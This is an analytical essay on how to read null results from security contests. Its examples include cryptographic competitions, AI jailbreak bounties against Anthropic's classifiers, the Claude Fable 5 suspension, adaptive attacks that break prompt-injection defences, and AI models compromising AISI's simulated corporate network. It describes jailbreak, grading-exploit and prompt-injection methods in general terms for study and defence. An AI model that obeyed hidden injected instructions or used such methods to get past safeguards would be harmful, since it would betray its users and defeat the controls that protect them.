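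The evidence about RSA-2048 also covers much less than a customer might think. In 2017 a team led by Czech researchers showed that software from the chipmaker Infineon chose prime numbers predictably, which made its keys easier to factor than properly generated ones. An attacker could factor one of its 2,048-bit keys with roughly 100 years of processor time, or about five weeks on a thousand processors. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on some 760,000 identity cards, even though the general problem of factoring had not become any easier. By contrast, the HACMS red team attacked a whole aircraft, but for only six weeks.

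### How often do null results mislead?

Most of these stories became famous because the system broke after a long time, so they don't show that unclaimed prizes usually precede a disaster. Suppose 1,000 products have prizes that nobody wins in the first five years, and people later break 100 of them. Writers will pick the five most dramatic cases. If people had broken 500, writers would still have five to pick, quite possibly the same ones. The stories prove that a null result can mislead, but we can't tell from them whether the failure rate is 10 per cent or 50.

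The cases missing from the record could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. People seldom write about products that nobody broke, so the published stories probably exaggerate the danger. But some products lost their users before anyone competent examined them, and others have flaws that their finders are still keeping quiet. These products count as successes only because no flaws in them are publicly known. Later searches with stronger tools, including AI systems that find old bugs, can correct part of that error.

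To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the contests before knowing their results and follow every system for years. Churchill's table of lock and safe contests between 1817 and 1867 helps a little because it includes the failures. In the 13 lock-picking attempts that went ahead, the challenger failed in seven and claimed success in six, and at least four of those six claims were disputed. Five designs survived their first contest in the table, but by 1859 three of them had been picked or were claimed to have been. Churchill selected the contests for a history of the industry, though, and five designs would be too few to estimate a rate even if they had been chosen at random.

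NIST's competition allows a better estimate of the failure rate, because everyone knew the entrants at the start. Fifteen schemes reached the third round, after more than two years of expert attack. Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour* quotes Katz, who was concerned that SIKE was the second of these schemes to be broken in six months. The other was Rainbow, which one cryptographer broke in a weekend. At least two of the 15 schemes, or 13 per cent, were therefore broken.

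Bernstein, who wrote qmail, made a fuller count in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He counted a scheme as broken if a known attack brought it below the minimum security NIST had asked for, a lower bar than a total collapse like SIKE's. By his count, about half of the 69 first-round schemes had been broken. Of those still unbroken when that round ended, after roughly a year of public scrutiny, about a quarter had been broken since. The schemes NIST selected for the second round had done slightly worse, with about a third broken.

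Bernstein had schemes of his own in the competition and has criticised NIST's decisions, so he is not a neutral observer. The rate may be higher among the selected schemes only because more people attacked them. Still, a quarter is one of the few available estimates of how often a design that has survived serious attack turns out to be flawed within about five years. It applies to new mathematical schemes, whose authors publish everything and whose attackers gain by reporting what they find. There is no comparable count for commercial products, where the sponsor often controls the rules and some people who find flaws have better offers elsewhere.

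## Bounties for breaking the safeguards of AI models

Developers of AI chatbots now pay outsiders to attack the safeguards that stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer usually writes the rules and judges the entries, as Bernstein did for qmail. Some developers also publish how long the entrants worked and how close they came to winning, so readers can judge how much the contest's design had to do with a prize going unclaimed.

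### Two tests of one defence

Anthropic guards its Claude models with "constitutional classifiers", separate AI models that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden content. The list might permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from them. In the original design, one classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut the answer off partway.

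*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, which Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Entrants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its jailbreak got the model to answer. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on all ten.

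Nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months. The researchers' best estimate is that entrants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and entrants' own reports, and warn that it may be too high. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the bottom of the range.

Anthropic paid entrants $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. In nine of the 113 reports, the guarded model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It never answered more than five in any report with the same detail as an unguarded model.

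The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. No contestant could break a filter that blocked every message, so a contest that finds no flaws is hard to interpret without the filter's rate of false alarms. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that the prototype was impractical and retrained the classifiers. The revised system raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

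Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, describes a public demonstration of the revised system in which participants tried to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another "borderline" because the participant had supplied parts of one answer and reworked the prompt for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the winners as four teams, who earned $55,000 between them.

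| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Entrants | About 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | Automatic grader during the test |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
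| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The second group succeeded with less effort, so the amount of effort does not explain the difference. The lower refusal rate is an obvious possible explanation, but the narrower topic, the wider pool of entrants and the instant feedback could each have helped, and Anthropic did not vary these factors one at a time. The result also depended on the deadline, because Anthropic could have announced another null result if the demonstration had closed after five days.

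Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have a harder time. He would have no grader, so he could find out whether an answer was right only by trying to follow it. The company could also investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness, but it left them unchanged during the demonstration. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

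Neither contest paid well on average. Dividing the prizes by the estimated hours gives about $19 an hour for the first and $15 for the second. The best entrants earned far more, but a specialist who was unsure of winning could probably have made more by consulting, as Schneier would have predicted.

### A null result that experts overturned

Anthropic kept changing the classifiers and offering money for breaking them. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the version guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four designs that human red teams had attacked. It counts an attack as "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

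| Design | Queries by red teams | High-risk attacks | Attacks answering all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap check, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The second design judges each answer together with the question, because an answer can look innocent when a classifier reads it alone. This takes more computation, so the third design screens everything with a small classifier and sends about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The production version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on signals the guarded model already produced while writing its answer. This version needs about a fortieth of the computation of the second design. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic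 that ended on 1 January 2026. Nobody can therefore dismiss its null result because it refused nearly everything, as they could with the prototype.

The third design's null result can be checked against a second search of the same system, which is rarely possible. The bounty's entrants made 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks, which the entrants had missed.

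The null result for the production version comes from about 1,736 hours of work and only a third as many queries. The production version may well be stronger, but a similar search had already missed universal jailbreaks in a system that had them, so nobody should assume that this search was likely to find any that existed.

Cunningham and colleagues measure improvement by the number of high-risk attacks per thousand queries, which fell from 0.0088 for the third design to 0.0051 for the production version. These figures are consistent with steady improvement but don't establish it. The first rate is based on five attacks and the second on only one. If the production version were no better than the third design, testers would find 1.7 high-risk attacks on average in its 198,000 queries, and there would be a 48 per cent chance of their finding one or none. Even if it were no better than the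 oldest of the four designs, that chance would be about 12 per cent. Anthropic had also changed half the questions and raised some of the rewards along the way.

These bounties also show that the estimated cost to break a model's safeguards depends on whose hours are counted. The person who found the one high-risk attack on the production version reported spending 30 hours on it, which would cost $3,000 at $100 an hour. All the entrants together spent 1,736 hours to produce that attack, which would cost $173,600 at the same rate. The larger figure includes the failures, so it is a better guide to what an average attacker should expect to spend, while the smaller one is more relevant to a defender who worries about the most talented attacker.

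### Contests held in private

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs bounties on its biology safeguards. For its model GPT-5.5, it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology questions. It vetted the entrants and made them agree not to disclose what they found.

Such a prize is harder to win when there are more questions. If an attack had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting an answer to each question, it would succeed on all five of OpenAI's questions 33 per cent of the time, but on all ten in Anthropic's first test only 11 per cent of the time. "Universal" can therefore describe quite different achievements. OpenAI's bounty wasn't necessarily easier overall, because its questions may have been harder.

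Bounty programs have good reasons for secrecy. A published jailbreak for biological weapons would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop, and an open contest gives them an excuse for trying. But secrecy also makes a null result harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't know how many people entered, or how long they worked, can't estimate how likely the contest was to find a flaw if one existed. Vetting may also exclude hobbyists who are good at jailbreaking but want to stay anonymous.

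A non-disclosure agreement removes another check on the judge. Guninski could publish the errors he found in qmail after Bernstein rejected them, and Qualys could return to them fifteen years later. An entrant who has signed one can't appeal to the public if she thinks the judge is wrong.

Secrecy can also distort a sponsor's record. Suppose a company holds ten private contests, somebody wins four of them, and the company announces only the other six. Each announcement is true, but the public sees six contests and no breaks. If readers knew that the company always announced contests that nobody won, they could treat silence as a sign that somebody had won.

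Anthropic's standing bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), has similar rules. It offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets answers to the program's biology questions. Participants may say they took part but may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic decides which submissions to reward by its "sole criteria and discretion". However, its researchers have published the hours, the number of queries and the partial successes from several campaigns. OpenAI or any other sponsor could publish the same information without revealing any attacks.

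### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak took a major commercial model out of service for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. At the same time it released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations only. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's classifiers passed risky requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

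At the launch, Anthropic said an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports, citing Anthropic's safety report, that entrants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a specific task. A thousand hours is little more than a quarter of the effort that produced a universal jailbreak in February 2025, so the bounty alone was weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

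Quartz (2026) reported that the US government, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations had also tested the models, spending thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first period of testing. AISI's progress was a more useful warning than the number of bounty hours because it suggested what specialists might achieve if they continued.

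Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and published screenshots of its answers. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also distinguished between the model's own refusals, which users can sometimes get around in nearly any chatbot, and the separate classifiers, which it said were still working.

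Screenshots cannot settle such a dispute. They don't let a judge repeat the attack, and nobody can tell from a picture which model wrote the text. This makes them weaker evidence than a file that crashes a program. But the public had no independent way to check Anthropic's reply either.

The report that led to the suspension came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

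Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

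The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. A 99 per cent success rate against one known technique doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

### Whether one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said that it had never promised perfect resistance, and that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so developers held to that standard would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely. It had aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. It also objected to the procedure, because the government's letter gave no details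 of the security concern and the government had described its evidence only verbally.

There is a reasonable case on the other side, though it has to be reconstructed because, according to Anthropic, the letter did not make one. Three days after a launch, an official who sees one safeguard fail cannot know whether the failure is isolated or the first sign of a wider problem. The model was, by the company's description, exceptionally good at breaking into computers. A suspension can end after two weeks, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. The official would also have had to rely on Anthropic's assurance that the finding was minor, and Anthropic was losing customers every day the model was unavailable.

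If nearly every model has narrow jailbreaks, finding one is about equally likely whether the model's safeguards are good or bad. By Bayes' rule, the finding then barely changes the odds that the safeguards are bad, and a rule that withdraws every model with a narrow jailbreak would not separate the dangerous models from the rest. The odds would change more with evidence that the jailbreak gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, or that the same method works on many tasks.

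On the published evidence, Amazon's method did neither, so it did not justify a lasting withdrawal. A short pause to find out is easier to defend, especially if the government had not yet seen how weaker models performed on the same tasks. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be better evidence if it came with CAISI's own description of the tests.

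The episode also shows how a single finding can push a developer to block more legitimate work, as Herley's argument predicts. But developers can also face pressure to block less. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes changing the company's biology classifier so that it would block many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### A scale for jailbreaks

During the suspension, the government and Anthropic had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

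Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily he could learn the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. She can raise it if she thinks it understates the danger, for instance because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a severe flaw in widely used software, but she can't lower it. This makes it somewhat harder for a developer to play down a finding. But the four scores still require judgement, and a developer could set them too low.

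If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

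This seems the right way to measure the harm that one jailbreak adds, but when another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the baseline rises and everyone else's jailbreaks get lower severity scores. Scores for new findings could therefore keep falling while the total danger grows, which could mislead a regulator who looked only at the scores.

If Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0. Anthropic was therefore proposing a standard under which the report that led to its product being shut down might have counted for nothing. That is a reason to have somebody else apply the scale, but not to reject it, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that gives him what he can already get from an unguarded tool.

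A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. The same flaw can therefore be rated less severe if a bounty hunter reports it privately than if she posts it online. This is sensible as long as nobody else finds the flaw, but a low score for one reported jailbreak is little evidence about those that nobody has reported.

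When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In its safety report on the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic makes a similar but different claim, that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". A universal jailbreak might not be critical if it gave attackers only a modest advantage, and a narrow one could be critical if it exposed a sufficiently dangerous flaw.

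Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic also did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it had let AISI test Mythos 5. AISI was the tester that had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Losing one of the most capable testers lowers the chance of finding a serious flaw, so Anthropic's failure to find one is weaker evidence that none exists than it would have been with AISI taking part.

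### What specialists find, and what it costs them

AISI has reported universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That is a stronger kind of result than anything it had found on Fable 5 by the launch, because progress towards a universal jailbreak proves only that the safeguards have some weaknesses, not that a universal jailbreak exists.

AISI's brief first look at Fable 5 does not show that the model was safer, because another month might have been enough to finish breaking its safeguards. A fair comparison would give the same people the same access to both models for the same number of hours, on tasks of equal difficulty. Even then, the team might know more about one company's safeguards than the other's.

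FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, tries to make such comparisons easier by reporting the cost of breaking a model's safeguards in dollars. On its July 2026 leaderboard, breaking one model cost about $58 and another about $278. FAR.AI found no way to break two other models, and it lists the cost of breaking them as above $14,200.

Reporting a minimum cost to break a model is more informative than reporting that nobody broke it. The two unbroken models cost at least 51 times as much to break as the $278 model, and at least 245 times as much as the $58 one. The minimum also shows how far the search went before it stopped. The true costs could be $15,000 or $15 million, and nothing on the leaderboard favors either figure.

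The bound also applies only to FAR.AI's search method. Someone with a new idea might find a jailbreak in an afternoon, or might get one from a friend without searching. SIKE would also have looked extremely expensive to break by the methods known before 2022. The $14,200 is less than half the $35,000 that Anthropic offers for a universal jailbreak, so a bounty hunter with a good chance of being paid could afford to search for longer than FAR.AI did.

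The low figures are firmer evidence than the high ones. A safeguard that can be broken for $58 doesn't protect against a serious attacker, unless monitoring catches them or the answers they get are useless.

### Who decides whether an answer counts

A jailbreak contest is harder to judge than a SAT contest, where the judge can check an answer by putting the values into the formula. Judging a jailbreak means deciding whether a piece of writing about, say, a nerve agent would help somebody make one. Few people are qualified to do this, and testing it by experiment would be too dangerous.

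In their first test, Sharma and colleagues used an unguarded model to answer each forbidden question, and a language model turned those answers into a list of points. Another language model then counted how many of the points appeared in an entrant's answer. An entrant passed a question by scoring at least half as many points as the unguarded model. This is quick and fairly consistent, but it measures how closely an answer resembles the unguarded model's, not whether the answer would work. If the unguarded model made a mistake, an entrant could score points by repeating it.

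Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. A very long answer, for example, could earn points for its length while being much less useful than its score implied. The contest therefore exaggerated some partial successes. It may also have diverted effort from finding more dangerous attacks, because entrants worked on whatever paid.

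Graders can also wrongly fail a submission. In the second test, the automatic grader was itself a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, including 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of all submissions. It regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because a grading error could have denied them a prize.

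Some disputes are about what the contest is testing. One report in the first test seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers then discovered that a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had detected harmful content. They did not count the report, because the classifier had worked. But an attacker would not have cared which part of the system had failed. Bernstein had made a similar distinction when he blamed qmail's flaw on the way other people started the program. Sharma and colleagues did recommend testing the whole system from then on, not only the classifier.

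People can disagree about what counts as a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define it as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject, but their contest required all ten. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority of the questions, but their claim that nobody found one for the production version depends on requiring all eight. The one high-risk attack on that version got answers to at least six, so it could count as universal under the looser definition, and the claim would then be false.

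The practical reason for the stricter rule is that making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who gets stuck on one may fail. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If he needed detailed answers for ten independent steps, his chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration, because real steps are not independent and an attacker can try again or look up the missing part elsewhere.

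An answer that gets past the safeguards can also be less accurate than one from an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions with known answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and to 49 per cent with the other. An expert might notice the errors, but an amateur who needed the model's help probably wouldn't. A judge who checks only whether the model refused will therefore overestimate the harm, by an amount that varies between attacks.

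### Why success rates rarely compare

Developers often summarise such tests with an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer, but comparing these rates can be misleading. In Sharma and colleagues' paper, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent of a sample of prompts from the first bounty. A later version, also without classifiers, did so for 86 per cent of a different set of prompts. Comparing the two rates makes it look as though the model had become six times easier to jailbreak.

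The main difference was in the prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16 per cent of the bounty prompts, probably because entrants had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information. For the other set, the researchers had thrown out any prompt that failed on such a model. Safety training therefore stopped about one in eight of the attacks that could have worked in the bounty set, and about one in seven in the other. The two results are close when both count only attacks that could have worked, though partly by luck, since the tests also had different pass marks.

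The same correction makes the classifiers in the first test look less impressive. They reduced the success rate on the bounty prompts to 0.5 per cent, but only 16 per cent of those prompts could have worked, and roughly one in 30 of that group still did.

The number of attempts also affects the result. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests as single messages, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could retry whenever the classifiers blocked it. According to SC Media, the attacker succeeded on 5.4 per cent of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. The two Fable 5 results can both be correct, because an attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try will usually fail in a single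 test but has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 400.

Comparisons within one test are safer. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 faced the same automated attacker on the same tasks, so the gap between 5.4 and 56.6 per cent is good evidence that Fable 5 resisted that attacker better. Anthropic says that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. The rates also do not show how Fable 5 would fare against an adaptive attacker, which would know how the safeguards worked and design its attack around them.

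## Experiments that keep the defence and strengthen the attacker

A prize can go unclaimed because the system is sound or because the attackers were not skilled enough to break it. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the system unchanged and bringing in a better attacker. If the better attacker breaks it, the flaw was there all along and the earlier attackers missed it. If the better attacker also fails, the sponsor has stronger evidence that the system is sound, but still knows little about whether someone more skilled could break it.

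The comparison works only if the defence, the rules and the definition of a win stay the same. Anthropic's first two tests of its classifiers don't qualify, because the company also changed the questions and made the filter less strict. The company came closer with its third design, which experts broke after the bounty's entrants had failed.

### Defences that disabled the test

The idea has a longer history in image recognition. An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network gives it the wrong label. The usual attack calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the network's error, makes those changes, and repeats.

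In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine newly published defences against such images. Seven of them relied on disrupting the attacker's calculation, for instance by adding randomness. This stopped the standard attack, which the inventors had used to test their defences, from finding the harmful images that still existed. The researchers adapted the calculation to each of these seven defences, and defeated six completely and the other in part.

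Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues did the same with thirteen newer defences in 2020. The inventors had tried to use adaptive attacks themselves, but the team broke all thirteen. An inventor may stop searching once her own attack fails, while an outsider who hopes to break the defence has a reason to continue.

Testing a defence against stronger attacks can also produce evidence in its favour. One approach from that period trains a network on images altered to fool it, which the developers keep recalculating as the network learns. This defence kept much of its strength under the better attacks, so the failure to break it deserves more weight than the failures to break other defences did, at least for the kinds of image change used in training.

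### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the method to 12 defences for language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's.

In the original reports, attacks succeeded close to zero per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Against two other defences based on training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the attacks succeeded every time. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

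Their fullest comparison covers defences against prompt injection. They tried one fixed attack and then an adaptive search, which could make up to 800 attempts and learn from its failures. These are the results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
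| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could complete. Anthropic's prototype classifiers had the same weakness.

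With no defence, the fixed attack never worked on another model, GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time. An inventor who tested a useless defence on this model with the fixed attack would therefore have recorded a perfect score. Running the same test with the defence switched off would have shown her that the attack failed anyway.

The study shows that none of the 12 defences is robust, but some may still help. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget would have raised the lower rates, but they agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

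Their attackers also had more information than most real ones would. The search had access to a filter's confidence that each attempt was malicious, and another automated attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95 per cent with it. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped a defender little.

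The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they assumed plenty of computing power and did not measure how much of it a break required. Successful searches were usually quick, though, with a median of 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence.

If the 12 defences were a random sample, 12 breaks out of 12 would imply, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, that at least 78 per cent of defences with this sort of record can be broken. But Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences and left out plan-then-execute defences, such as CaMeL, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of their scenarios. In a plan-then-execute defence, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions cannot add a new one. Nasr and colleagues add that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks,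 since an agent often has to read a message before it can know what to do. Like a proof, this kind of defence excludes a whole class of attack by design, so a stronger attacker of the same kind has no advantage.

### Hundreds of people against one search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent.

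This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The human advantage therefore came largely from numbers and variety. The researchers think several independent runs of the search would also have done much better than one, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

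In larger contests, attackers can find many flaws even when most attempts fail. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI systems, invited people to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3 per cent) got an agent to break its rules. Nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks written for one model often worked on others.

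A later Gray Swan contest, described in a 2026 paper, focused on instructions hidden in material that agents read. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least resistant. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker with 600 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

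The two contests had almost the same overall success rate, a little over 3 per cent, but the models, tasks and entrants had all changed, so the similar rates do not show that agents had failed to improve.

Testers can also keep the same attackers while the defence improves. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that AISI's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. This was roughly a 40-fold improvement, but AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Two months later AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So the time its red team needed had depended partly on the methods the team had in 2025.

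### The network that was meant to last

In December 2026 AISI reported the results of attacks by successive AI models on Zero Energy, a simulation of the whole computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI had spent five months building the simulation. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

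An earlier AISI simulation, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended network with a planted route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The network had separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI told the models the objective but gave them no hints.

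| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three are OpenAI models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

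If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have reported that a hardened network, reviewed by experts, had withstood every attack. That report would have been true, but little guide to how the next model would perform. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol itself, 12 failures in a row would rule out only a success rate above 22 per cent. Twelve successes in a row put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 78 per cent.

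The network also had a flaw its builders had missed. They had meant the models to start outside and break into the exposed machines first, but a mistake in a router's settings let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside and so reach the protected services directly. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise".

This weakens the evidence that the Astra models can get into a hardened network from outside. It matters less for the comparison between models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed. The specialists' review of the network was also another null result despite a serious flaw. They had built the network and were confident enough to predict that it would last the year, but none of them had reported the flaw. For the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test two starting positions, one outside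 and one inside.

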